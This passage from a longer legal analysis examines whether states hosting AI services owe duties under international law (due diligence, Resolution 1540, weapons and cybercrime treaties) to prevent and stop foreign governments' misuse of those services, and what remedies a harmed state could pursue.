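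Some measures could still be unreasonable. An operator may be using a stolen access key, and suspending the account would also cut off its rightful owner. Closing a reseller's whole network to stop one spy could cut off thousands of innocent customers. The Czech Republic says that a state's measures must respect human rights, so B should be able to check a warning and choose a narrower response. B also doesn't have to succeed. If the operator returns under another name three days later, B is not in breach for that reason, but it must act again once it learns of the new account.

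### The known cases

None of the published cases clearly shows that a host state broke the duty. Their weak points differ:

| Case | Did it violate another state's rights? | How much did the AI service contribute? | How serious was the harm? | Did the host government know in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical attack on State C's hospitals | Yes, on most views | Significantly | Serious | No, unless somebody told it |
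| Russian espionage in Europe and North Africa | Yes for France and the African Union, doubtful for others | Heavily, at every stage | Probably serious | No public evidence |
| Russian "research centre" in Latin America | Probably not | Modestly | Doubtful | No public evidence |
| Tracking of Uyghurs in Syria | Unclear | Heavily | Serious for individuals, unclear for Syria | No public evidence |
| Rocket software in Yemen | Depends on the rocket's use | Significantly | None reported | No public evidence |
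| Distillation of Claude | No, apart from any rights of the host state | Wholly | Commercial | Yes, at least after Anthropic's February report |

The espionage case shows that the strength of a complaint can depend on which state makes it. The Russian group stole identity records from a North African government authority. The African Union considers that kind of access unlawful, so the victim would have a good argument on its own view of the law. A European government that sees no violation without physical damage or loss of functionality would find it harder to complain if someone copied its emails.

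Argentina would face a different difficulty over the Russian "research centre", because it has denied that the duty exists in cyberspace and so could hardly accuse the United States of violating it. The operation also did not depend much on ChatGPT.

In Syria, Claude translated messages between the operator and potential informants in real time, so its contribution is clearer than in most cases. The people most at risk were individual Uyghurs, but the Corfu Channel duty protects states. Human rights law protects individuals, including against foreign governments, but Coco and Dias describe that protection as a duty to people within a state's jurisdiction. It is uncertain whether someone in Syria comes within American jurisdiction because an American company's model translated a message.

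The rocket case might fall under a separate duty in the Geneva Conventions, which require states to ensure respect for the laws of war. Coco and Dias say this includes preventing violations by private parties over whom a state has reasonable influence, even abroad. They add that a state breaches this duty only if the harm occurs. The group's test apparently failed, but if the group had fired a working rocket at civilians, the United States might have had to explain what it did about American companies' services.

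In the hacking, propaganda and surveillance cases, a claim would probably fail for lack of evidence that the host state knew about the misuse, even if the victim state won every other argument. The providers generally found the operations themselves and closed the accounts. The duty would matter more if a provider ignored what it found, or if a victim state traced an attack to an AI service and the host state refused to act.

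### Stopping known misuse

Suppose C's investigators find a stolen access key on the operator's server and send B the details. B then has credible notice of a serious, ongoing attack, and every government that accepts the duty would expect B to act.

B needs an office that can receive the warning at any hour and pass it to somebody with authority over the company. B must then investigate by asking the company who holds the account and what the customer has been doing. It must act quickly, because OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep API records for only about 30 days, after which the evidence may be gone. B also needs the power to make the company preserve records.

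If the warning proves correct, B must be able to have the account suspended. Most companies would probably suspend it voluntarily, since their own rules forbid hacking. A legal power matters when a company refuses, is slow or disputes the evidence.

B should also tell C what it has found, and warn any other state whose networks appear in the operator's requests. Governments disagree about whether the law requires this. Kreuzer finds them reluctant to commit themselves and describes a duty to notify as only beginning to emerge. Estonia lists other help a host state could give, depending on the circumstances, such as sharing data about the incident and prosecuting those responsible.

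Even this limited duty requires some preparation. B can order a suspension only if its parliament has created the power to do so, and it can respond to warnings only if an official is responsible for reading them. Buchan's claim that states must have a minimum of laws and institutions is convincing to that extent, because a duty to stop an attack would otherwise have little effect.

### Preventing misuse in advance

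A duty to prevent foreseeable misuse would go much further. B would have to regulate all AI services before anyone had identified a particular attack. B might impose know-your-customer rules and require companies to assess how foreign governments could misuse their models, to report serious cases, and to keep records long enough for investigators to use them.

The legal basis for such a duty is weak, since even the governments that accept the Corfu Channel duty disagree about prevention. Switzerland's position that a state must take measures to "stop or minimise the risks" of cyber incidents could cover prevention, but it is tied to incidents of which the state is or should be aware. Ireland's version of the duty is triggered by an identifiable risk, so a general worry about hostile governments would not be enough. If B learned that A's intelligence service had set up a front company to buy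 access to AI models, that might qualify, at least if Ireland's version is read to include foreign customers.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a broader argument, based on the right to life, that states must address threats to life from AI developed on their territory. Human rights bodies require states to protect people against threats such as disease and natural disasters, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that a state can be responsible for serious damage abroad that originates in its territory. This argument could support rules against attacks on hospitals, though not against most espionage or propaganda. But the Inter-American Court was dealing with environmental damage, and a duty to anticipate what a foreign intelligence service will do with a commercial product would go considerably further.

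Customer identification is the hardest measure to derive from the present duty. Luo lists it as a possible measure, along with record preservation, reports of high-risk activity and targeted suspension. Luo would adjust the rules to the severity and likelihood of harm and to the provider's control over the infrastructure and leverage over the customer. Under such rules, a company might have to verify customers who want a powerful hacking model but not those who want help with homework. This seems a reasonable way for a government to exercise care, but that does not show that international law requires it.

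Even Costa Rica, which wants states to take basic precautions beforehand, does not mention checks on the customers of online services. Such checks are also hard to demand under Austria's standard, which is what an average good government would do, until more governments adopt them. The case for requiring them would be stronger if they became common, cheap and effective, or if B did nothing despite knowing that state-backed operators were repeatedly using anonymous accounts.

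Scholars also disagree about when C could complain. Coco and Dias say that a state breaches the Corfu Channel duty only once somebody commits an act contrary to another state's rights. On that view, C would have to wait for an attack before challenging B's failure to legislate. Kreuzer argues that a breach does not require harm. C could then object to dangerously weak rules before an attack, though it would still have to show that B owed it better ones.

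### When neglect becomes complicity

B could fail in all these respects without being complicit in A's attack. Complicity under Article 16 of the Commission's articles on state responsibility requires B to aid or assist A. In the 2007 Bosnian genocide case, the International Court of Justice explained that complicity requires positive action, while a state can violate a duty to prevent by doing nothing. Complicity also requires the state's organs to be aware of the wrongful act, so constructive knowledge is not enough. The Commission's commentary adds that the state must give its help with a view to facilitating the act.

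Allowing a company to sell access to the public would not meet that test. B would come much closer if it gave A's intelligence service free use of a government-owned model, knowing that A was using it to attack C's hospitals. B's offence would then be supplying the model, and C would not need to prove that B had failed to supervise anyone.

The case is harder if the company discovers A's operator and wants to close the account, but B's security service asks it to keep the account open so that the service can monitor the operator. If B only delays action while it investigates, C would probably have to rely on due diligence. If B instructs the company to keep serving the operator, the company's conduct may become B's own, in which case B has helped the attack continue. B could reply that it wanted intelligence and did not intend to help A. That might defeat a claim of complicity on the Commission's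 account of intent, but B would still have known about the attack and let it continue.

Oyarzábal has asked the Commission to clarify how due diligence relates to Article 16. Human rights bodies increasingly expect states to regulate companies whose activities cause violations abroad, and Oyarzábal asks whether failing to do so could ever amount to aid or assistance, as well as a breach of the duty to regulate. If it could, neglect would be much harder to distinguish from complicity when a state knowingly left its AI companies unregulated. The genocide judgment weighs against that result because it required positive action for complicity.

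## Do weapons, terrorism and cybercrime treaties demand more?

A host state that denies any general duty of diligence in cyberspace still has specific obligations under treaties and Security Council resolutions. The strictest obligations cover biological and chemical weapons, and they require states to have laws and controls in place before anyone attempts an attack. The rules on hacking are weaker, and the newest hacking treaty is not yet in force. Most of these instruments were aimed at terrorists and criminals, so they fit state-backed operators less well.

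### Resolution 1540

The most detailed obligations come from the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*. The Council adopted it unanimously under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every UN member, as Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) explains.

Paragraph 1 forbids states from supporting non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It concerns the state's own conduct, so a private company's sale of access to a model would not normally breach it.

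Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against non-state actors making, acquiring or using such weapons, and against attempts, assistance and financing. An AI company is a non-state actor, so State B's law must apply to a company that helps a customer build a weapon. The resolution does not specify what the company must know to be liable. Criminal law usually requires knowledge or intent, so a company deceived by its customer would probably commit no offence.

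Paragraph 3 requires controls to prevent the weapons from spreading. States must secure sensitive items, police their borders and control exports. They must also have end-user controls, which are checks on who will receive an item and what they will do with it.

The resolution defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". An intelligence officer following orders would ordinarily fall outside that definition, which more plausibly covers officials who act on their own account. One could argue that the officer is still a non-state actor because no government can lawfully authorise work on a biological weapon, but that reading would turn a resolution about terrorists and smugglers into one about governments' own weapons programmes.

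Paragraph 3 is more promising because it does not mention non-state actors. It requires controls against proliferation in general, which, as worded, includes exports to a foreign government. This reading carries political risks. Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI makes the identity of the end user more important, because a customer can retrain a civilian model for military work, so the stated purpose of a sale means little. But governments disagree about which foreign users are dangerous. Kim warns that relying more on end-user checks could shift the resolution's focus from non-state actors to states and draw countries into other countries' rivalries.

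### Is an AI model a "related material"?

The controls in paragraph 3 apply to the weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials". That term includes technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use such a weapon, but only if a multilateral treaty or arrangement covers it or a national control list includes it.

A general-purpose AI model could meet the second condition but not the first. AI alone is generally not a listed item, according to Kim, and the resolution does not oblige any state to list it. The WTO notes that each state may adopt whatever control lists it considers appropriate. A host state can therefore keep AI models outside paragraph 3 by leaving them off its list, unless an international arrangement covers them.

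Listing them would also be difficult. In 2020 the United States introduced a control on certain software for analysing satellite and other geographic images. One criterion was that the software used a particular kind of neural network. Companies objected that this merely described a widely used civilian technique.

Export controls may cover a model's answers even if they don't cover the model itself. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an arrangement among exporting states, controls information required to develop, produce or use the items on its lists, and the Australia Group does something similar for chemical and biological items. If a model gave a foreign customer an unpublished method for producing a listed toxin, that answer could be controlled technology. However, both groups exempt information in the public domain. Much of the information in a model's answers comes from public text, and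 neither exemption was written for a system that combines many public facts into instructions nobody has published.

Paragraph 3 does not mention technology sent over a network, but UNICRI (2024), the UN's crime and justice research institute, includes such transfers in its checklist for the paragraph. It also lists a "catch-all" clause, which typically lets a government control an unlisted item if the exporter knows or suspects that it will go into a weapon. A catch-all would suit hosted AI better than a list of models. National law determines whether a remote customer's use of a model counts as an export.

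### Compliance, and AI at the Council

By March 2026, 185 states had submitted a first report on their compliance, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). But a state can submit a report without having passed the relevant laws. Only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have passed export control laws, according to the UN disarmament office's newsletter, *1540er Issue #4* (2026).

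The committee that oversees the resolution has published a guide to export controls, but the guide is voluntary. The committee's expert group had only six of its nine members in March, and the United States and Russia disagree about how much freedom the group should have.

Governments have raised AI at the UN Security Council without proposing to amend Resolution 1540. The UN mission of the UAE, which hosts AI services, warned that non-state actors could misuse AI to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and called on governments and technology companies to develop safeguards and monitoring together. Britain's MacNaughtan, in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, said that the spread of new technologies had made the threat more acute. The 1540 Committee must finish a full review of the resolution's implementation by December 2027, and that review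 would be a natural time to decide whether paragraph 3 covers AI.

Much of the other discussion is about using AI for enforcement. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm peace research institute, describes how AI could be used to classify products and screen end users.

### The biological and chemical weapons conventions

Resolution 1540 does not change the older weapons treaties, which apply directly to governments. Article III of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids parties to transfer biological weapons to anyone or help any state acquire them. A host state that ran its own model for a foreign biological weapons programme would violate this article. It is less clear that the state would be in breach if a private company sold the programme access to a model.

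Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons within its territory or under its jurisdiction or control. This is a duty to act in advance, and it has no exception for foreign actors. But if a laboratory abroad makes the weapon with advice from a model hosted in State B, B could argue that the development took place elsewhere. That argument is weaker if the model did much of the design work, since that work took place on computers in B.

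The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 avoids much of this difficulty. It forbids parties to assist "anyone" in any way with prohibited activities, and requires them to impose the same prohibition on people and companies in their territory. B's law must therefore prohibit a company from assisting a chemical weapons programme abroad, whether a terrorist group or a government runs it. The convention also requires parties to help each other with legal proceedings.

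The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce it with an AI system that verifies compliance. The proposal would not regulate AI companies.

### Terrorism

Resolution 1373, which the Security Council adopted soon after the attacks of September 2001, covers much more than terrorist financing. It requires states to prevent people who finance, plan, facilitate or commit terrorist acts from using their territory against other states. This duty is close to the Corfu Channel duty, but it binds every UN member and expressly requires prevention. States must also give each other early warning of terrorist acts and assist with criminal investigations.

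The resolution does not define terrorism or exclude people who work for a government. An operation that disabled hospitals to terrify a population might qualify as terrorism, but ordinary espionage and most propaganda would not.

The UN Security Council's terrorist financing rules forbid anyone in a state's territory to make funds, economic resources or related services available to terrorists. The Council has confirmed that the asset freeze in its sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaida covers resources used for internet hosting or related services. The freeze would plausibly also cover an AI subscription for a listed group, but foreign intelligence services are not on that sanctions list.

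The Terrorist Financing Convention of 1999 is narrower. In *Ukraine v. Russia*, the International Court of Justice held in 2019 that the convention covers financing by state agents but not by a state itself. In 2024 it held that "funds" does not include the means of committing terrorism, such as weapons or training, so access to an AI model would probably not count. The court found Russia in breach of the convention only for failing to investigate Ukraine's reports of suspected financing.

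The 1999 convention requires states to consider making financial institutions identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, but no treaty has an equivalent provision for AI companies.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN adopted its cybercrime convention in December 2024 and opened it for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. By 4 December 2026 it had 96 signatories, including the European Union, but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to enter into force, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Russia, which initiated the treaty, planned to submit it for ratification by the end of 2026, with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.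 The United States has not signed, and the United Arab Emirates had not signed by late September.

The convention would require parties to criminalise hacking, data interference and intentional assistance with either. These offences, as set out in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), have no exception for people who work for a government. State A's operator would therefore be a criminal suspect in State C, although State A would probably not hand them over.

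A general-purpose AI company would rarely commit an offence under the cybercrime convention by supplying its models. The convention covers the supply of programs "designed or adapted primarily" for cybercrime, and only if the supplier intends that use. A model built to order for a hacking gang could qualify. Selling stolen access keys to hackers could also be an offence.

In practice, the convention would help C obtain evidence. B would need a contact point available 24 hours a day. At C's request, B would have to preserve specified data for at least 60 days, which could save an AI company's records from routine deletion. C could then ask B to obtain and disclose the records. But B could refuse if it thought that helping would harm its security or other essential interests, and these provisions do not oblige it to close the operator's account.

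The convention requires much less on prevention. Each party "shall endeavour" to develop policies that reduce opportunities for cybercrime. The suggested measures include encouraging service providers to improve security, but they do not include checking customers' identities. The convention leaves a state's other international obligations unchanged, so it would neither replace the Corfu Channel duty nor settle whether that duty applies.

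Some host states already have similar obligations to preserve and share evidence under the Council of Europe's older Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. The United States is a party to it, but China and Russia are not.

### Proposals to extend the cybercrime convention to AI

Governments are already discussing a protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China's proposal would make it a crime to spread false information intentionally with AI. The proposal would also allow providers of advertising, technical support and payment services to be held liable if they knew or should have known that customers were using those services for crime. If "technical support" included AI services, AI providers would have a strong reason to investigate their customers. Russia's draft covers the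 criminal use of AI along with extremism, public disorder and many other subjects.

The United States says it is too early for a protocol because nobody has tested the main convention in practice, according to the CADE Project's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*. Britain wants proof that neither the convention nor other international rules already cover the problem. The European Union wants any new offences to be narrow and specific to cyberspace, while Norway opposes adding offences where technology does not materially change the crime. New Zealand argues that a new technology does not by itself justify new treaty obligations. Anjum and Abdalla say that the convention is technologically neutral, so it can already cover hacking with AI.

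That last objection is convincing for the hacker but less so for the provider. The existing offences require intent, while China's "should have known" standard would not. But China attached that standard to a proposal that would also criminalise some speech.

A formal negotiating session will run from 18 to 29 January 2027, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Presidency note for the possible Protocol to the UN Convention against Cybercrime*. Even if governments agree on a text then, they cannot consider adopting a protocol until the convention has at least 60 parties.

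### A biological weapon and a network intrusion

Suppose a private group abroad uses a model hosted in B for several weeks and gets substantial help toward a biological weapon. In a second case, the group is a front for a foreign government's weapons programme. In a third, a foreign government uses the model to break into a hospital network.

| What must the host state do? | Private group seeks a biological weapon | Foreign government seeks a biological weapon | Foreign government breaks into a network |
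|---|---|---|---|
| Have a criminal law in place | Yes, and it must cover assistance | Yes, for development within its territory or jurisdiction | Only under a cybercrime treaty that binds it |
| Control what the company sends abroad | Yes, for listed technology | Yes, on the wording of paragraph 3 | Not under these instruments |
| Check the customer | Yes, when listed technology is exported | Yes, on the same reading | No |
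| Act on a credible warning | Yes, by enforcing its laws | Yes, where its laws and controls apply | Yes, if the Corfu Channel duty binds it |

In the first case, B would breach Resolution 1540 if it had no law against helping such a group, even if the weapon failed or the police arrested everyone in time. In the third, C would normally have to wait for an attack and then meet the conditions of the Corfu Channel duty.

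The weapons rules still do not guarantee that B will detect misuse. A question about growing a bacterium may come from a vaccine maker, and the Biological Weapons Convention permits peaceful work with dangerous organisms. Resolution 1540 requires "effective" measures, which gives critics grounds to argue that B should make companies screen for and report dangerous requests. But no Security Council decision has applied that word to AI services.

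## What could a harmed state do about a breach?

Suppose State C traces the attack on its hospitals to an AI service in State B and sends B's government the operator's access key, but B does nothing. If B owed C a duty to act, C can demand that B stop the misuse and repair the damage. C has to build and bring the case itself, because no international prosecutor will do it, and most of the evidence is in B. C can take B to an international court only if B has consented.

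### Notice and demand

C begins by notifying B of its claim. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, C may specify what B should do to end the breach and what form reparation should take. C should give B the access key, the times of the attacks and the systems affected, and ask B to make the company preserve its records. If the request takes six weeks to pass through diplomatic channels, the company may already have deleted those records.

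A dated notice also makes B's knowledge much easier to prove. B can still argue that the warning was not credible or that it could not have done more, but it can't claim that it was never warned. C also doesn't have to prove that A's government was behind the attack, which Japan accepts in its position in the CCDCOE collection. But Japan's example of a warning that triggers the duty involves hackers who receive money or other support from the host state, and B has no such ties to A's operator.

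### Proving what B knew

If C sent no notice before the attack, it would need other evidence of what B knew. Britain had the same difficulty proving what Albania knew. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice allowed a victim state that cannot investigate on the other state's territory "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". Such indirect evidence has special weight when it rests on a series of linked facts that lead logically to one conclusion.

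The reason for this rule applies to provider logs held in B, because C's police cannot seize them. C could rely instead on traces in the hospital network, data from the operator's rented server and B's replies to its letters. But these facts might not prove that B's government knew about the operator. The court inferred Albania's knowledge from what its look-outs could see from the shore, and B's officials cannot observe an AI company's servers in a comparable way. Even the complete logs might show only that the company could have noticed the operator. C would need evidence connecting the company's knowledge to the government's, such as a report the company had filed or an earlier warning from another state.

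The logs may also have disappeared. In *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022), which decided what Uganda owed the Congo, the court said it could apply the burden of proof flexibly when the respondent was better placed to establish certain facts, but could not presume that missing evidence would have supported either side. If the company deleted its logs before anybody complained, C cannot ask the court to assume that they would have proved its case. C has a better argument if B received C's notice and let the company delete them anyway, because the court counted Albania's failure to investigate as a sign that it had known about the mines.

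The host state might have the logs and refuse to produce them, citing national security or customers' privacy. In the Bosnian genocide case, Serbia withheld papers of its defence council from the International Court of Justice. The court's vice-president, Al-Khasawneh, argued in a dissent that the court should at least have drawn inferences more freely because of the refusal. The majority kept to a demanding standard of proof, so a host state might lose little by refusing.

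Providers' published reports would be of limited help to C. In 2022 the International Court of Justice repeated that it treats material from a single source with caution and prefers evidence produced at the time of the events by people with direct knowledge of them. The original logs, or testimony from the employees who found the account, would therefore be more useful than a company's summary. The court also gives particular attention to reliable statements by a state's representative that go against that state's interests. An admission by one of B's ministers that the government had ignored a warning could be very valuable.

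### Tracing the loss to B's omission

A state that breaks an international obligation must make full reparation for the injury it causes. It may have to restore the situation that existed before the breach, pay compensation for losses, or give "satisfaction", such as an acknowledgement of the breach. B cannot retrieve every copy of the patient records, so C would mostly want compensation for repairs, emergency care and harm to patients. Compensation is not meant to punish the state that pays it.

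Three judgments of the International Court of Justice show how widely the outcome can vary:

| Case | What the state did wrong | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| *Corfu Channel* (1949) | Albania failed to warn ships about mines | £843,947 |
| Bosnian genocide case (2007) | Serbia failed to try to prevent the Srebrenica genocide | None |
| *Armed Activities* (2022) | Uganda's forces committed abuses, and Uganda failed to restrain others in territory it occupied | $325 million |

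In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice awarded Britain the full amount it had claimed: £700,087 for the *Saumarez*, £93,812 for the *Volage* and £50,048 for deaths and injuries (*Corfu-Compensation*, 1949). Albania did not take part in the hearing. In March 1950 a British minister told Parliament that the government would discuss payment with Albania "at an early date" (UK Parliament, 1950), but the two countries did not settle until 1992, when Albania agreed to pay $2 million.

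Uganda was ordered to pay the Congo $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for damage to property and $60 million for damage to natural resources, according to the UN (2022). The Congo had asked for $11 billion, according to The Citizen's *UN court orders Uganda to pay DR Congo $325m as war damages* (2022). The award is a poor guide to what a state would owe for neglect alone, because much of it was for what Uganda's own soldiers did.

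To get compensation, C must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between B's breach and its loss. In *Corfu Channel* the link was direct because a warning could have stopped the ships from entering the minefield. The court ordered Albania to pay for the whole loss even though someone else had laid the mines. In 2022 it cited that case to show that when several states or groups contribute to an injury, one of them may have to repair all of it. A's responsibility would therefore not necessarily reduce what B owed.

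B would still be responsible only for its own omission, which Buchan says affects both compensation and countermeasures. *Corfu Channel* shows that this need not reduce the compensation, because if a timely warning would have saved a ship, the failure to warn caused its loss.

In the genocide case, by contrast, the court awarded Bosnia no compensation. It could not conclude with enough certainty that Serbia would have averted the killings by doing what the law required, so it only declared that Serbia had broken its duty. The legal scholar Gattini, whose article the Nuhanovic Foundation summarises, criticised the reasoning as contradictory, although Bosnia had not explicitly asked for money. The criticism has some force, because Serbia could not escape responsibility by arguing that its efforts would have failed, yet the possibility that they would have failed saved it from paying compensation.

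In the hospital case, whether B's inaction caused the harm would depend largely on dates. Suppose A's operator copied the patient records on day 8, C warned B on day 10, and the operator disabled the laboratories on day 20. Unless B should have known earlier, its inaction did not cause the theft of the records. Its failure to act on the warning may have caused the laboratory shutdown, but B would reply that the operator could have opened another account or used an open-weight model. C's answer would depend on the logs. If the model wrote and tested the disabling commands on days 18 and 19, the link between B's inaction and the shutdown is fairly direct. If it only translated emails in the first week, closing the account on day 11 might have changed nothing.

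C would prefer the rule that the court applied to Ituri, the Congolese district that Uganda occupied, where Uganda had to prove that its failures had not caused a particular injury. But the court applied that rule because Uganda was the occupier, and elsewhere in the Congo the burden stayed on the claimant. B's authority over its own territory probably would not shift the burden to B, because the court rejected that idea in *Corfu Channel*.

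The 2022 judgment gives C some help. The court refused to extend its reasoning in the genocide case to Uganda and said that the causal link it requires may vary with the rule and the injury. It also held that a claimant who has clearly proved an injury need not prove its exact size, and that in exceptional cases the court can award a lump sum. But it dismissed the Congo's claim for damage to its economy as a whole because the link to Uganda's conduct was missing, as Fietta's *ICJ Awards Democratic Republic of the Congo US$ 325 million for Damage* describes. C could reasonably hope for compensation for damage done through the same account after a clear warning. If C complained only that B had no law on customer checks, it would have to show that such a law would have stopped this operator, which would be much harder.

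### Finding a court

Even a state with strong evidence needs a court with jurisdiction. After the Corfu Channel explosions, the UN Security Council recommended that Britain and Albania go to the International Court of Justice. Albania later objected to the court's jurisdiction, but the judges ruled by fifteen to one that Albania had consented in a letter of 2 July 1947 (Kaur, 2023). Bosnia could sue Serbia because the Genocide Convention allows parties to bring disputes to the court. The Congo could sue Uganda, but the court had no jurisdiction over its claim against Rwanda, whose forces fought Ugandan troops in the Congolese city of Kisangani.

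The United States, which hosts several leading AI companies, would be difficult to sue because it withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s. C would need a treaty that both countries had joined and that covered the dispute. Völkerrechtsblog suggests the UN Cybercrime Convention as a model. Under Article 63, a party can request arbitration if negotiations fail, and can go to the court if the two sides cannot agree on how to organize the arbitration. But the convention is not in force, and its disputes clause covers only obligations under the convention. C might use the clause to complain that B had refused to preserve records, but not that B had broken the Corfu Channel duty.

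The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change, and would not need the host state's consent. An opinion might settle whether the duty exists in cyberspace, but it would not award the harmed state anything.

### Why the hospitals could not easily sue

Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, so the hospital group would have to rely on C's government or sue in a domestic court. Under the rule of state immunity, one country's courts generally cannot hear claims against another country. Many countries make an exception for injury or property damage on their own territory, but Völkerrechtsblog shows that they define it differently:

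- American courts require the whole wrong to take place in the United States. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a claim over Ethiopian wiretapping failed because the surveillance originated abroad.
- British law requires an act in Britain but not the presence of a foreign agent. In spyware cases against Saudi Arabia and Bahrain, Judge Knowles refused immunity at first instance, holding that it was enough for one of the acts that caused the harm to happen in Britain.
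- Canada, Argentina and Israel require only that the damage occur on their territory, but no court has applied this version to a cyber operation.

Völkerrechtsblog argues that when an attack is routed through a third state, a victim might overcome the attacking state's immunity, but the third state would still escape liability because nobody could prove that it knew about the attack. This is a real problem, but the hospitals would have to overcome B's immunity first. B's failure to close an account took place in B, so their claim would almost certainly fail under the American version of the exception and probably under the British one. Under the Canadian version, they might get past immunity if patients were injured or equipment was damaged. They would then need a domestic law that made B liable to them, because B owes the Corfu Channel duty to State C, not to the hospitals.

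The AI company does not have state immunity merely because it operates from B. The hospitals might therefore do better to sue the company, if they could show that it was negligent under the applicable domestic law.

### Countermeasures and their limits

C could also put pressure on B without going to court. France says that a failure of due diligence can justify political and diplomatic measures, including countermeasures, or a referral to the Security Council. Denmark also accepts countermeasures if the usual conditions are met. The Czech Republic reserves such a response for a "manifest violation". None of the three states mentions AI services in its position.

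As a countermeasure, C might suspend a trade concession it had promised B by treaty. Under Article 52 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), C must first call on B to comply, then announce its decision and offer to negotiate. In an emergency, C may skip the announcement and the offer, but not the call to comply. C must suspend its countermeasures if B's wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can issue a binding decision.

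Countermeasures must also aim to make B comply, not to punish it, and should be reversible where possible. They cannot involve force or violate fundamental human rights. They must be proportionate to the injury from B's own breach, which is its failure to act, not the attack on the hospitals.

C might want to break into the company's systems to shut down the operator's account or copy the logs. Copying the logs would resemble Britain's minesweeping in Albanian waters, which the court held unlawful. Shutting down the account might be easier to defend as a countermeasure, but it could damage the service for customers who had nothing to do with the attack.

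C also takes these steps at its own risk. If a court later found that B had owed no duty, C's countermeasure would be unlawful. That risk is greatest against a country such as the United States, which has not accepted that the duty exists. C can avoid it with a response that is lawful in any case, such as cancelling a government contract where the terms allow it.

### Pressure without a legal claim

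No state is publicly known to have formally claimed reparation from another for failing to exercise due diligence over a cyber operation. Some have raised the issue politically. After a criminal ransomware group attacked the Colonial Pipeline fuel network in May 2021, President Biden said that Russia had some responsibility to deal with hackers on its territory, though he did not accuse its government of the attack. In January 2022, after American requests, Russia arrested members of another ransomware group, REvil. In July 2021, following attacks on Microsoft's email software, the European Union urged China not to allow its territory to be used for malicious cyber activity, but it relied on the UN's voluntary norms.

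Governments have reasons to stop there. Schmitt argues that a state supporting restrictive rules for cyberspace also limits its own freedom to act there. If C held B responsible for neglect, B or another country could use the same argument against C later. C might also have to reveal how its intelligence services traced the operator.

C would probably get faster results by contacting the AI company directly, since the company can close an account without deciding whether B has broken international law. If the company refused, C could restrict the company's business in C or ask allies to raise the matter with B. The effect of these measures would depend on C's importance as a market and a partner. The United States, for example, would have far more leverage over a small country that hosts data centres than a small country would have over the United States.

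Private pressure may end the misuse, but it would not pay for the hospitals' losses.

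## Can customer identity checks keep hostile states out?

For State C, keeping State A's operator off the service is much better than compensation after an attack. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are one way State B could try to do that. Banks have used them for decades, and in 2024 the US government proposed making companies that rent out computing power run them too. It does not appear to have adopted the rule, which would probably not have covered companies that only sell access to a model. AI companies have begun checking some customers voluntarily.

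### The steps of a check

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, describe what American law requires of banks. An AI company that followed the same steps would:

1. collect the customer's name, address and registration number, and the names of the people who run the business;
2. verify these details against official registers and identity documents;
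3. find the beneficial owners, meaning the people who really control the business (in the US definition, anyone with substantial control or at least 25 percent of the ownership);
4. screen all the names against lists of sanctioned or restricted parties, and question riskier customers more closely;
5. watch for use that does not fit the customer's stated purpose;
6. report suspicious customers to the government;
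7. keep records that investigators can use later.

In the hospital case, A's operator registered as a small software firm. The firm may exist, with an office and a director who holds a valid passport, so the first two steps might turn up nothing. A's intelligence service won't appear among the shareholders, and screening works only if the firm is already on a list. A also has an advantage over ordinary criminals. It issues passports and runs a company register, so its operator can present a genuine document with false contents.

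The later steps depend less on the operator's honesty. If a firm that claims to write accounting software starts asking about hospital networks in another country, the provider has a reason to investigate, even if the firm's documents look valid. Records can help C even if the name on the account is false, because the payment card, photograph and network addresses may lead to other accounts.

Each report would also give B's government the actual knowledge that triggers the Corfu Channel duty. If the government required reports but left them unread, it would be easier to accuse of breaching that duty than if it had never received any.

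### Renting out computers and selling access to a model

Two kinds of business could carry out these checks. A company that rents out computing power, known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because it bills for them, but it normally can't see what the customer runs on them. A company that sells access to a model can usually see the prompts and answers, which makes the fifth step much more useful.

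Egan and Heim's proposal concerns the first kind of business. US export controls restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a general ban on such rentals, partly because it might push Chinese companies to develop alternatives. They also saw an advantage in renting, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while a seller cannot recall a chip it has shipped.

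The proposed checks would apply only above a threshold, measured by the total number of calculations a customer's project uses. The suggested starting threshold is the amount needed to train a model like GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million, so the rules would affect only a handful of projects at first. Cloud companies could apply the threshold using their billing data, without looking at the customer's work. They might set warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, then end access at 100 percent if the customer had not passed the checks. They would also have to report customers who matched a high-risk profile, for example because the source of their money was unclear. A new unit in the US Commerce Department would run the scheme, with the power to make a company stop serving a customer.

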